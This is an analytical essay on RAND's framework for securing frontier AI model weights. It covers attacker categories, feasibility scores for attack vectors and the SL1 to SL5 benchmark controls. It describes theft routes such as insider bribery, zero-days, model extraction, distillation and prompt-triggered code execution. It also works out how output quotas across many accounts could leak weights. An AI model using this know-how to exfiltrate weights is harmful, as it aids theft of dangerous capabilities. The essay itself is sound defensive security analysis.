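| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Social engineering, which means deceiving a company's staff, is the easiest method overall. Even an amateur has roughly an even chance of making progress this way against an ordinary company, and for attackers at OC3 and above the chance is over 80%. Only two other vectors score as high as 3 for amateurs: attacking outdated software and using exposed passwords or keys. All three depend more on human lapses than on the attacker's skill, so a company can do a lot about them cheaply.

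Candidate placement requires an attacker to find and train people who can win sensitive jobs, which puts it out of reach of criminals but not of a state that does it routinely. Such a state may already have trained agents before it picks its target, because many organisations look for similar qualities in applicants. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, who passed information to the Soviet Union.

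The score for bribery rises from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3. RAND notes that recruiting an employee is easier and less risky than most people imagine, because the recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for. An employee who would refuse to help a foreign government might agree to help what looks like a cause they already believe in.

The number of vectors scored above 1 is a rough measure of how much each category can attempt. It is 10 of the 38 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase, 14 vectors, comes at OC3, partly because that category mixes syndicates and insiders. For OC5, 20 vectors have the maximum score. Each of those 20 would probably work against an ordinary company that a leading state had made a top priority, and the state would need far fewer.

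The score for misconfiguration barely changes with the attacker and reaches only 3 for the most capable state. This makes sense if success depends mostly on whether the company has made the mistake. But the same reasoning should apply to spare copies of the data, which score 5 for OC4 and OC5. RAND does not explain the difference. Perhaps almost every developer has some leftover copy, such as a backup or a file saved during training, and a better-resourced attacker is more likely to find it.

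The two zero-day rows separate an attacker with one or two unknown flaws from one with dozens, who may get through several layers of defence. According to a 2017 RAND study, the median zero-day went undetected by anyone else for about five years after its exploiter discovered it.

Air gaps do better in the table, but they can still fail. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET that identified, over 15 years, 17 malicious programs built to cross air gaps by USB device, all suspected to come from states. One expert said tests on classified networks found unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year.

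### Eight, nine or about a dozen

RAND wanted to show companies which threats they might miss if they thought only about criminals. In the body of the report, it counts eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for OC4 or OC5 (a score above 1). The opening summary instead puts the number that are infeasible for non-state attackers but feasible for states at "about a dozen".

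The table gives nine such vectors: intentional backdoors in access control systems, model extraction, side-channel attacks, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover, candidate placement and organisational leverage (using investments or legal pressure to force an organisation to give access). Eight of them already score above 1 for OC4, but military takeover does so only for OC5. RAND may have counted only those eight, though its wording also covers vectors that first score above 1 for OC5.

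"About a dozen" does not match the stated rule. A looser rule, which counts vectors that score at most 2 for OC3 and at least 3 for OC4, comes closer with ten. Replacing OC4 with OC5 raises the count to 17. These totals depend on the cut-off, so they are approximate. A company that faces a state should care about all of these vectors, as well as the many that criminals can use.

### From one attempt to many

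A score of 1 means that a single operation has anywhere from almost no chance to a one-in-five chance of success. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, well within the range for a score of 1. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If each attempt has a 1% chance instead, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is under 10%. Both cases score 1 in the table, though a company would want to respond to them very differently.

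The attempts probably aren't independent, though, especially when they have the same target. Suppose the 10% is only the chance that a company has a certain flaw, which any attacker would find. The first attempt succeeds if the flaw is there, and otherwise all ten fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 10% however many attackers try. The chance would be closer to 65% for ten operations against ten companies with different systems. An attempt can also change the odds of later ones, since a company that notices an intrusion may fix the weakness, and attackers may learn from failure or share what they find.

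The scores are also hard to combine within one operation. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the plan works only about half the time. But a patient attacker can try other routes when one fails, which raises the odds. RAND says the scores do not capture an attacker's ability to combine vectors creatively. The scores are useful for deciding which methods to worry about, but nobody can calculate the probability of a theft from them.

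### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about the four groups of ordinary digital break-ins. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks. Academics study these subjects less, or fewer attackers use these methods. The experts were especially divided on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale, although zero-day access belongs to one of the digital groups.

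Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were or would become, and RAND counts this as a consensus. Estimates of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had already used ordinary access to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the table of numbers that links words to the model's internal calculations. It was unclear whether a thief could recover the rest unnoticed, or would find one part useful. The scores of 1 for criminals and 3 for OC5 show almost none of this uncertainty.

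The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Eight of the nine vectors that only OC4 or OC5 can use fall outside the four digital groups, so they combine the attackers and the methods the experts were least sure about. The scores are therefore much more reliable for amateurs and criminals than for the attacks companies have the least experience with.

The experts generally disagreed about attacks that rely on people, but they agreed that insiders were a significant danger. RAND notes that insider threats can involve many of the nine groups, not only human intelligence.

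### Why the scores may be too low, or too high

RAND thinks it prudent to assume that the scores may understate the threat. It expects that attackers, especially states, have methods unknown to security experts, and that new ones will appear. Most advanced state-linked intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, so an analysis based on known cases would miss some methods and underrate others. In one case, Chinese hackers acquired an exploit linked to the US National Security Agency and used it at least four years before its discovery. The scores may also understate the threat because states can reuse existing tools at low marginal cost and a company's own government has additional powers.

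These are good reasons to distrust the low scores for OC4 and OC5. They apply less to amateurs, whose attacks companies see all the time. Some of the scoring rules also make the scores too high for a well-defended company, because they assume a victim at SL1 and the most capable attacker in each category. The table probably overstates what a criminal could do to a company with a well-run security team and may understate what a leading state could do to anyone.

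The scores also describe feasibility in 2024, so they may be out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking. It did not mark the search for zero-days or the use of known flaws. AISI has since measured gains in AI models' hacking ability, which suggests that the scores for those two vectors could also change quickly, especially for attackers with little skill of their own.

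RAND reused the method in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Twenty experts took part, ten in person at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely. Their list has 44 vectors in the same nine groups. Six are new, including former employees, casual conversation and someone looking over a researcher's shoulder.

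Some of the results look quite different from those of 2024. The experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including software supply chain compromises, which scored 1 for OC1 in the 2024 table on weights. This difference could reflect a real change in the threat, or the fact that insights are stored on many more devices than weights are. The experts also rated human intelligence threats highly feasible at every level, whereas the 2024 table gives all five human intelligence vectors a 1 for both OC1 and OC2. That difference makes sense because people can pass on ideas in conversation but not weights.

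The higher scores in 2026 could also come from the way the experts voted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked for yes-or-no ratings, combined them and converted the result to a five-point scale. If 20 experts all think an attack has a 55% chance of success, all of them may answer yes, and the attack could end up with a 5. Under the 2024 definitions it would get a 3. The newer scores seem to measure how many experts consider an attack feasible, while the older ones measure how likely it is to work. A higher score in 2026 is therefore not enough to show that stealing weights has become easier.

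## How attackers and scores become five security levels

The categories describe attackers, and the scores estimate which methods would work for them. To set out how much protection a system needs against each category, RAND defined one security level per category. Each definition begins with "a system that" and describes an outcome. The table quotes RAND on the strength of each claim and paraphrases the attacks.

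| Level | Strength of the claim | Attacks covered | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Attempts by amateurs | OC1 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, made with moderate effort or without a particular target | OC2 |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Crime syndicates or insiders | OC3 |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | Ordinary operations by institutions with leading cyber capabilities | OC4 |
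| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | The highest-priority operations of the most capable such institutions | OC5 |

The first four definitions describe systems that will probably stop a given class of attack, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that a system would stop an OC5 operation. Under a literal reading, a system could meet the SL5 definition even if nobody knew whether it would stop such an operation. This weaker wording fits RAND's view that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that experts disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

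The word "most" probably matters less. It is missing from SL1 and SL3, so taken literally, SL3's guarantee against crime syndicates is stronger than SL2's against lone professionals, which RAND is unlikely to have intended. RAND isn't always careful with the qualifiers, and a summary in the same chapter describes an SL5 system simply as one that "is protected from" top-priority operations.

Other sources vary in how much of the wording they keep. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) repeats all five definitions with their qualifiers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) shortens the SL5 claim to "could plausibly thwart", so the doubt is again about whether the system would stop the attack. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, explains SL5 as being the priority target of a state's cyber operation, which describes the attacker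 (OC5) but not how well the system resists.

None of the definitions includes a number. RAND does not say how probable "likely" is, how large a majority "most" means, or what period of time either word covers. Suppose an SL4 system stops 90% of OC4 operations and faces five independent ones a year. It would meet the definition, but its chance of getting through three years without a theft would be about 21%.

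### Definitions and benchmarks

Each level also has a benchmark system, an example set of controls that RAND's experts judged to be roughly the minimum for meeting the definition. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes the levels as security thresholds and the benchmarks as the way to achieve them.

A company can therefore claim a level by saying either that its system would stop the attackers or that it has put the listed controls in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer whose policy follows RAND's security goals and principles rather than its concrete measures. This leaves the developer free to find better controls but makes its claim harder to check, because an auditor can confirm that a control is in place much more easily than that it would stop an intelligence service.

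### The rule that assigns controls to levels

RAND collected possible controls from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its interviews, then assigned each one to a security level. The level matches the least capable attacker category that scores above 1 on the attack vector the control counters. For example, OC3 is the least capable category that scores above 1 for a large stock of zero-days, so defences against them belong at SL3. Each level's benchmark also includes all the controls from the levels below it.

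Under this rule, only one of the 38 vectors, military takeover, first needs a defence at SL5. But the SL5 benchmark adds a long list of controls, most of which strengthen defences that began at lower levels. The rule accounts for very little of SL5 because it only sets the level at which each defence starts, not how strong it should be at each level.

Four vectors show how the rule compares with the controls RAND actually listed.

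| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Level under the rule | Relevant controls at that level | Stronger controls at later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws with a patch available | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | SL1 | Updates to company devices within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Updates within 7 days at SL2 and, for critical flaws, 2 days at SL3 (longer for production systems) |
| Single zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | SL2 | Searches for flaws in the company's own systems, and rewards for outsiders who report them | Two independent security layers at SL3 |
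| Large stock of zero-days | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | SL3 | Two independent security layers | Four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | SL4 | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on a machine's emissions | Added noise, time delays and constant computing time at SL5 |

Patched flaws fit the rule well. Amateurs can exploit them, so the SL1 benchmark requires updates, and the later benchmarks shorten the deadlines.

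Single zero-days fit less well. The SL2 controls might find an unknown flaw in the company's own software, but they are unlikely to find one in a third-party web browser. A more direct defence is to assume that an attacker's zero-day has worked and to have another layer behind the one that failed. RAND introduces independent layers only at SL3, citing "occasional access to zero-days". The SL1 benchmark does provide some protection earlier than the rule requires, because it includes modern processors that make certain flaws harder to exploit.

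Similarly, the rule points to SL3 for the large stock of zero-days, but RAND calls for four layers at SL4, citing the large number of zero-days that state attackers have. For both zero-day vectors, the heavier defence starts with the first category that scores 4, although the rule requires only a 2. RAND does not describe a threshold of 4, but it would be a sensible way to limit the use of an expensive control, and the experts may have reasoned this way without writing it down.

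Side-channel attacks nominally follow the rule, since some protection against them begins at SL4. But RAND says SL4 does not require full protection, and it reserves the more advanced measures for SL5. An OC4 operation has a 20% to 40% chance of making progress this way against an ordinary company, so meeting the SL4 benchmark still leaves some risk from the attackers it is supposed to stop.

Other vectors depart from the rule more clearly. Amateurs score 2 for exploiting spare, poorly protected copies of the weights, which should put the defence at SL1. But the SL1 benchmark allows some copies outside the main cloud storage, and the requirement to track or prevent copies begins at SL2. Amateurs also score 2 for prompt-triggered code execution, in which text sent to a model causes the surrounding system to run the attacker's code, but AI-specific controls start at SL2. Staff vetting comes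 earlier than the rule implies. Only OC4 and OC5 can place their own candidates in jobs, but the SL3 benchmark includes background checks, presumably because they also help against other insiders.

RAND says that the scores "informed" the assignment, and that it also considered how controls interact and how many layers of defence a system needs. It revised the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation and looked for reasonable compromises when experts disagreed.

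### How far the scores support the levels

A score of 1 counts as infeasible under the rule, although it can mean up to a 20% chance of success. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3, so the rule requires no specific defence against them at SL3. If five of the nine each had a 15% chance of success and one syndicate could try all five independently, it would make progress on at least one 56% of the time. Criminals' real chances are probably far lower for most of these vectors, and their chance of a successful military takeover must be close to zero.

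SL1 is also somewhat circular, because the scores assume a victim that already has the SL1 benchmark in place. Amateurs still score above 1 on ten vectors, so under the rule the benchmark leaves those ten open to the attackers it should stop. This can be consistent with the definition, because partial progress counts as success in the scores, and an amateur who gets in with a stolen password may never reach the weights. But RAND says elsewhere that SL1 is not enough for reliable security "against all but the most trivial attackers", which is a more modest claim than the definition makes.

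The same assumption limits the evidence for the higher levels. The scores estimate what an OC3 operation could do to an ordinary company. RAND did not publish scores for a company with the SL3 controls, so the table cannot show how much those controls reduce the attacker's chances. The experts judged that the listed controls would be roughly enough, but RAND did not test this.

RAND found that the experts agreed strongly about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, disagreed over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5, so their judgement deserves more trust at the lower levels. They also agreed more about which controls each benchmark should include than about which controls matter most, so it is hard to know how much protection a company loses by leaving one out.

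Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed this problem more directly in their work on algorithmic insights. They asked experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was and how well defenders could counter it. They then calculated "gap scores" by comparing attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defence, and used these to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This is still expert opinion about a different asset, but it does compare the controls with the attacks. A similar exercise for weights would make the 2024 benchmarks more convincing.

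### Why RAND chose fixed levels

RAND notes that the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and similar general security frameworks had moved away from predefined levels and towards helping each organisation set its own requirements. This approach is useful because a small shop and a hospital do not need the same controls.

RAND is concerned that, without a common reference, organisations can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, which is a problem when a theft could harm the public. RAND also offered its levels as a rough blueprint for frontier safety frameworks, which in 2024 often had graded levels of their own but no concrete plans for security measures.

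RAND cited three sets of standards as precedents. They cover narrower subjects and can be specific because systems of one type have much in common. ISA/IEC 62443 applies to industrial control systems, such as those that run factories. Its security levels are the closest to RAND's because they also depend on the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, assigns levels 1 to 4 to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a supplier has protected the process that builds a piece of software.

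AI developers are similar enough to make this comparison reasonable, since they all need to protect very large files that they use constantly. But they are much harder to assess than an encryption device, which a laboratory can take apart and test. An AI company includes employees, offices and suppliers, and no laboratory can find out how it would fare against an intelligence service.

Even a narrow scale can make a system seem safer than it is. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes SLSA Level 3 for all software, but RAND warns that a program can meet that level while relying on others that don't, and that the supplier could still deliberately insert malicious code. The SL5 benchmark also seems to contain an error, since it calls for a protective enclosure at FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6, a level the standard does not have.

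### The risk of box-ticking

Graded levels with lists of controls encourage companies to treat the list as the goal. RAND acknowledges that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. One could also object that any such framework treats security as enforcing a policy. Even perfect enforcement would not stop an attacker who took a route the policy had missed, and its writers cannot know every route.

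RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It repeats this caveat where the benchmarks borrow from existing standards. For example, SL3 refers to the then-upcoming Level 3 of CMMC 2.0, a US Department of Defense certification scheme for contractors. RAND says it means only the scheme's security measures, not its formal assessment.

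Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report, studied how US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards. They found four elements in every regime, at least to some extent: an organisation with the authority and resources to lead, security requirements, a way of verifying compliance, and a means of enforcement. The five levels can inform the security requirements but don't address the other three elements. Mitch and colleagues also distinguish prescriptive standards from outcome-based ones. RAND's levels combine both, because their definitions set an outcome and their benchmarks list measures.

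Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their version of the levels descriptive rather than prescriptive. They say it sets out what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain insight from a certain kind of attacker. They also say a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a level applies to a particular asset, not to the whole company. The 2024 report described its benchmarks as closer to the prescriptive approach. The two descriptions are compatible if "prescriptive" refers to how specific the lists are, since neither report obliges anyone to follow them.

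But RAND cannot control how others use the levels. A numbered scale with a list of controls is easy to turn into a requirement, and Thiergart and colleagues have already turned SL5 into a proposed standard. They argue that frontier AI needs data centre security standards that suit its uses, preserve productivity and allow for updates. If a government or a large customer made SL3 a condition of a contract, companies would have a reason to satisfy the list as cheaply as they could, despite RAND's disclaimer.

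Some of the controls are hard to meet in name only. From SL3 upwards, the benchmark includes attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code and an employee's credentials. The team tests each independent layer separately, and if one layer fails, RAND counts the system's security as having failed. A company could still hire a weak team or ignore its findings, but these tests can reveal problems that no one anticipated when listing the controls.

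It is unclear whether prescriptive or flexible rules lead to better security. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes worked best, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were. For a small number of companies with similar assets, a common list seems worth the risk of some box-ticking. Assessors should also ask whether the system would stop the attackers named in the definition, since a company could have every listed control and still not stop them.

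### Why strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another

According to RAND, a company can't offset weak staff vetting with excellent software security, because different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights. For example, an attacker can steal a forgotten, poorly protected copy however well the company guards the main one.

An attacker has to defeat every layer of security on a path. If the layers are independent, the attacker's chance of getting through is the product of the chances of defeating each one, so adding layers lowers it. Adding separate paths raises the overall chance of theft, because the attacker needs only one to work. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of stealing the weights through a software flaw and a 40% chance of doing so by bribing an employee. If the two are independent and the attacker tries both, the overall chance is 52%. Perfect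 software security would reduce this only to 40%, while halving the chance of successful bribery would by itself reduce it to 36%.

A company therefore should not average its controls to get its level. If it has SL4 network security but does nothing about insiders, it does not meet SL3. RAND does allow a company to reach the same goal in a slightly different way from the benchmark, so it could use an unlisted control that blocks the same attack path equally well. Faster software updates, however, could not replace vetting employees.

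For the same reason, RAND generally recommends that companies implement mature versions of the controls at one level before spending heavily on the next, especially because costs rise steeply from level to level. It makes an exception for companies that need to climb several levels within a few years, since they may have to start on the higher-level controls that take longest to implement before they finish the lower levels.

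## What the benchmark systems require from SL1 to SL3

Each benchmark includes the requirements of the one below it, often in stricter form. RAND's overview tables contain 26 entries for SL1, 40 more for SL2 and another 40 for SL3, grouped by type of control: protection of the weights, the model's resilience to hostile input, security of the rest of the network, personnel, testing, and the security team's capacity and policies. Only 30 of the 106 entries concern the weights directly. Most of the others protect laptops, passwords, offices and suppliers, where an attacker would probably start.

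RAND had five settings in mind: training, research on a finished large model (such as fine-tuning), use inside the company, public access through an API, and on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model itself. One list of requirements covers all five, so the same rules have to suit both a customer typing a question and a training program that rewrites every weight at each step. The rules fit on-premises deployment worst, because SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and a developer that gave its model to a customer would presumably have to hold that customer to the whole benchmark.

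The main changes from level to level are these.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Mainly in a commercial cloud | Servers only, never laptops | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated devices |
| Encryption in storage | 128-bit, best effort | 256-bit, with managed keys | As SL2 |
| Signing in | Password plus a text message or app | Physical security key | As SL2, with permissions that expire |
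| People who can read the weights freely | Relevant groups of staff | The relevant development team | Up to 50, on an isolated network |
| New copies | Few restrictions | Must meet the SL2 rules | Approval by several people, including an executive |
| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Review and test attacks by an accredited outside firm | Continuous test attacks, plus an elite outside team |
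| Security team | Possibly one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
| Independent security layers | No requirement | No requirement | Two |

### The weights at SL1 and SL2

An SL1 company keeps the weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, whose data centres already have guards, and buys its firewalls, antivirus software and sign-in tools. RAND thinks a company that invests this little in security should not build its own tools, because it would probably introduce more flaws than it fixed. The company encrypts the weights in storage and whenever they cross an untrusted network such as the internet. It gives access only to the groups of employees who need it and logs which account opened the weights and when.

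The 128-bit keys required at SL1 are too long to guess. A billion computers that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion years to try every possible key. Finding the stored key would be much easier, and SL1 has no rule about where the company keeps its keys. SL2 doubles the key length to 256 bits, but the more useful change is that the company must keep all keys in a key management system instead of ordinary files. Anyone who wants to decrypt the weights must also prove their identity, so an attacker who gets past the file permissions still has only encrypted data.

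SL2 also sets rules for what RAND calls sensitive interactions. These include opening the weights, working on code that can reach them, and changing any code or settings that affect the system's security. Employees can do these things only from the company's internal network, or through an encrypted connection to it, and must use a physical security key. They must use the key again if more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. The system records every interaction in a log that nobody can edit.

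RAND is less clear about copies. In its summary of SL2, RAND says it is critical to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. But its detailed list for SL2 allows for untracked copies that researchers may have made on other internal servers, as long as every copy meets the same rules. The company must either block copies that would break the rules or search its network for them regularly. The detailed lists don't require centralised storage until SL3. A company that wants the protection described in the summary should centralise storage at SL2, especially since stray copies are one of the easier ways to get at the weights.

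### Using the weights at SL3 without reading them

At SL1 and SL2, an authorised employee can read the entire weights file. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so almost all authorised users can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds of interface, and a security team may reject any of them or add its own.

One option is to offer a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary customers, the function could accept text and return only the model's output. Fine-tuning needs more than this, because in each round the model processes an example, the researcher's code measures how wrong the result was, and a backward calculation through the model determines how each weight should change. RAND proposes that the protected server do both the processing and the backward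 calculation. The researcher would send in the numbers that represent the input and receive the results of the final layer, then send back the error and receive only its effect on the input. Presumably the server would update the weights itself, since the researcher never receives them.

Certifying such functions is harder than checking that none of them copies the file. RAND points out that a function that returns a single chosen weight looks harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly to get them all. An engineer could also easily extract the weights if the server let researchers choose any formula for measuring error and returned the result, for instance by writing a formula that outputs one of the weights.

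Another option is to let researchers run any code on the protected server but limit how much data can come out. RAND suggests keeping the total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights. In its example, the server has one connection for uploading code and data and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to extract a terabyte. But RAND's example of a limit on accounts is 50, and 50 full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. Even one full quota, at 12 gigabytes a year, is slightly over the 1% limit. The suggested quota is therefore inconsistent with that limit, so a company that uses personal quotas also needs a cap on the total.

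A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore tells companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes. Under the quota, 50 accounts could extract this much in two months, while one account would need a little over eight years, so the quota is a strong defence against one dishonest researcher but a weak one against an attacker who controls many accounts.

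The remaining option is an isolated room where engineers can do anything they like with the weights, on computers with no outside connections, as long as no electronic device enters or leaves. This relies on people being unable to carry much away in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for work that needs the most freedom, but it is expensive and hard to expand, and companies may find it increasingly hard to ensure that nobody is carrying a hidden device.

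All three options make research harder. RAND notes that many existing workflows are incompatible with all of them because they give full access to the weights. These include workflows that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. A company that moves to SL3 would have to rebuild these tools or send their users to the isolated room, which could slow both safety research and product work.

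### One fine-tuning job at each level

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a one-terabyte model to answer medical questions. At SL1 she signs in with her password and a code from her phone, then copies the weights to the machine where she wants to work. This could be a company workstation, because SL1 requires the weights to be mainly, not exclusively, in the cloud. The log records that her account opened the weights but need not record what she did with them, and the company trusts her to keep them on its own systems.

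At SL2 she connects through the company's network and uses her security key. She can copy the weights to her team's server if it meets the rules on encryption and access, but not to her laptop. The company records her interactions with the weights. But her code still handles them in readable form, and if she stole them, the company would have to rely on its records to notice.

At SL3 the weights stay on their dedicated machines. A researcher using a standard method sends her medical examples to the certified functions and never handles the weights. If her method requires access to the model's inner layers, she uploads her code to the server that limits output to one gigabyte a month, which should be plenty for progress reports and test scores. If she needs to inspect large parts of the model directly, she has to work in the isolated room.

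A researcher who fine-tunes a model may have to wait, because her permissions expire and need renewal, a second person has to approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead. Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights, which is nearly as valuable as the original. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any full copy of the weights. RAND does not say whether a fine-tuned version counts as a copy. If it does, a laboratory that runs dozens of these experiments a week would need an executive's approval for each one. A more workable reading is that the new version can stay on the protected machines without special approval, as long as it has the same protection.

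### How many people should have access

The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 to use the isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies of the weights. RAND argues that better interfaces greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity, because researchers can do useful work without being able to take the weights.

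Nevo's example of a company head who is 98% sure of each employee helps show why this could work. If 20 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is about 33%. If every copy needs two people, a theft requires at least two thieves among the 20, and the chance of that is about 6%. The two would also have to find each other and get past the executive who approves copies. The 6% figure would be too low if a foreign intelligence service recruited several of the 20. Still, requiring two people removes much of the danger that led some experts to want such a small group.

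The number of people with access still matters against outside attackers, who can pose as any employee whose computer or credentials they control. Fewer accounts give them fewer chances. RAND's answer, good interfaces, also helps by making each stolen account less useful.

But the answer depends partly on limits on output, which the experts also disagreed about. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. If the sceptics are right, RAND's compromise relies more heavily on certified functions and isolated rooms, and the case for a very small group becomes stronger. Judging by RAND's quota figures, the outcome seems to depend a great deal on how a company sets the limits.

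### The defences around the weights

SL3 focuses on reducing the attack surface. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", so a company should assume that someone will find a flaw in anything it leaves exposed. Code that accesses the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible, and the machines that hold the weights should do nothing else.

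**Zero Trust.** On a traditional network, a device that gets inside can often reach much of it without further checks. Under Zero Trust, the network checks the user and the device each time, wherever they connect from. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a maturity model with four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. RAND assigns one stage to each level from SL1 to SL4. SL1 requires very little, since Traditional is the starting stage. At SL3 the company must also enforce its rules through software wherever it can. To show why this matters, RAND cites the millions of emails meant for the US military (.mil) that people have sent to addresses in Mali (.ml).

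**Insiders.** At SL3 the company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It tells staff that it monitors interactions with the weights, to deter theft, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports making concerns easy to report, but most of these cases had no known warning, so a company can't rely on colleagues to spot a thief.

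**Suppliers.** A supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. RAND applies this even to air-conditioning suppliers. Attackers once reached the retailer Target through such a contractor. The requirement is much harder to meet than SL2's review of new suppliers, because a developer can change its own practices more easily than those of a large software firm.

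**Testing and detection.** At SL3, RAND expects the outside testing team to include people with experience like that of Google's Project Zero, which searches for zero-days. The team can ask for any access that would help it test another part of the system. The company frequently compares its security software with a protected master copy to detect unauthorised changes. It also sets traps, such as a fake copy of the weights, stored on a poorly protected server, that triggers an alarm if anyone opens it. RAND included these traps although many experts believe they do not work.

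**Independent layers.** The certified functions and a limit on outgoing traffic could serve as the two layers that SL3 requires. If an attacker uses a zero-day to take over the server that holds the weights, the functions no longer help. A separate device that enforces the limit could still stop the attacker from sending out a terabyte, unless the same password controls both machines.

Customers can attack the model through its normal interface, for example by collecting enough answers to train an imitation, a method called distillation. At SL2, the developer adds private text before each customer's prompt, which gives attackers less control over the output. SL3 adds a separate program to detect hostile inputs, limits on how fast each account can use the model, and monitoring for unusual patterns. RAND considers these AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others because the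 field is new.

RAND says that extracting all the weights would probably take months even at 100 tokens a second. This estimate seems conservative for a single account. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so extracting a terabyte would take about 150 years. But a thousand accounts working together could do it in about two months. The speed limit therefore needs the monitoring that RAND also asks for, which looks for unusual activity within each account and across all users.

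SL3 also refers to two US government standards. NIST SP 800-171 sets requirements for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Level 3 of the Defense Department's CMMC 2.0 scheme is meant to protect the same kind of information from advanced persistent threats, skilled attackers who often work for states and may stay hidden in a network for years. RAND expected the Level 3 measures to be useful against persistent attackers who do not work for states, a more modest aim. Both standards cover general security well, but they do not address problems such as letting a researcher fine-tune a model without reading its weights, so a company that complied with both would still need the interfaces RAND describes.

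### RAND's 2026 standard for SL3

RAND's (2024) press release for the report named seven measures that companies should adopt first. Six appear in the benchmarks by SL3: centralised copies of the weights, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, outside testing, several layers of defence and insider-threat programmes. The seventh, confidential computing, appears at SL4. RAND said that none was in wide use but that companies could adopt all of them within a year. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* later reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not confirm the report.

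SL3 is therefore the level where a more precise list would help the leading companies most. NIST scheduled a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard", by Jair Aguirre of RAND, for an online workshop on 22 July 2026. The workshop was part of the effort to develop standards for AI data centres described in NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. On 25 August, RAND published what is almost certainly the same work, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). It contains 262 controls intended to protect model weights from organised cybercrime and insider threats, the same attackers as in RAND's 2024 framework.

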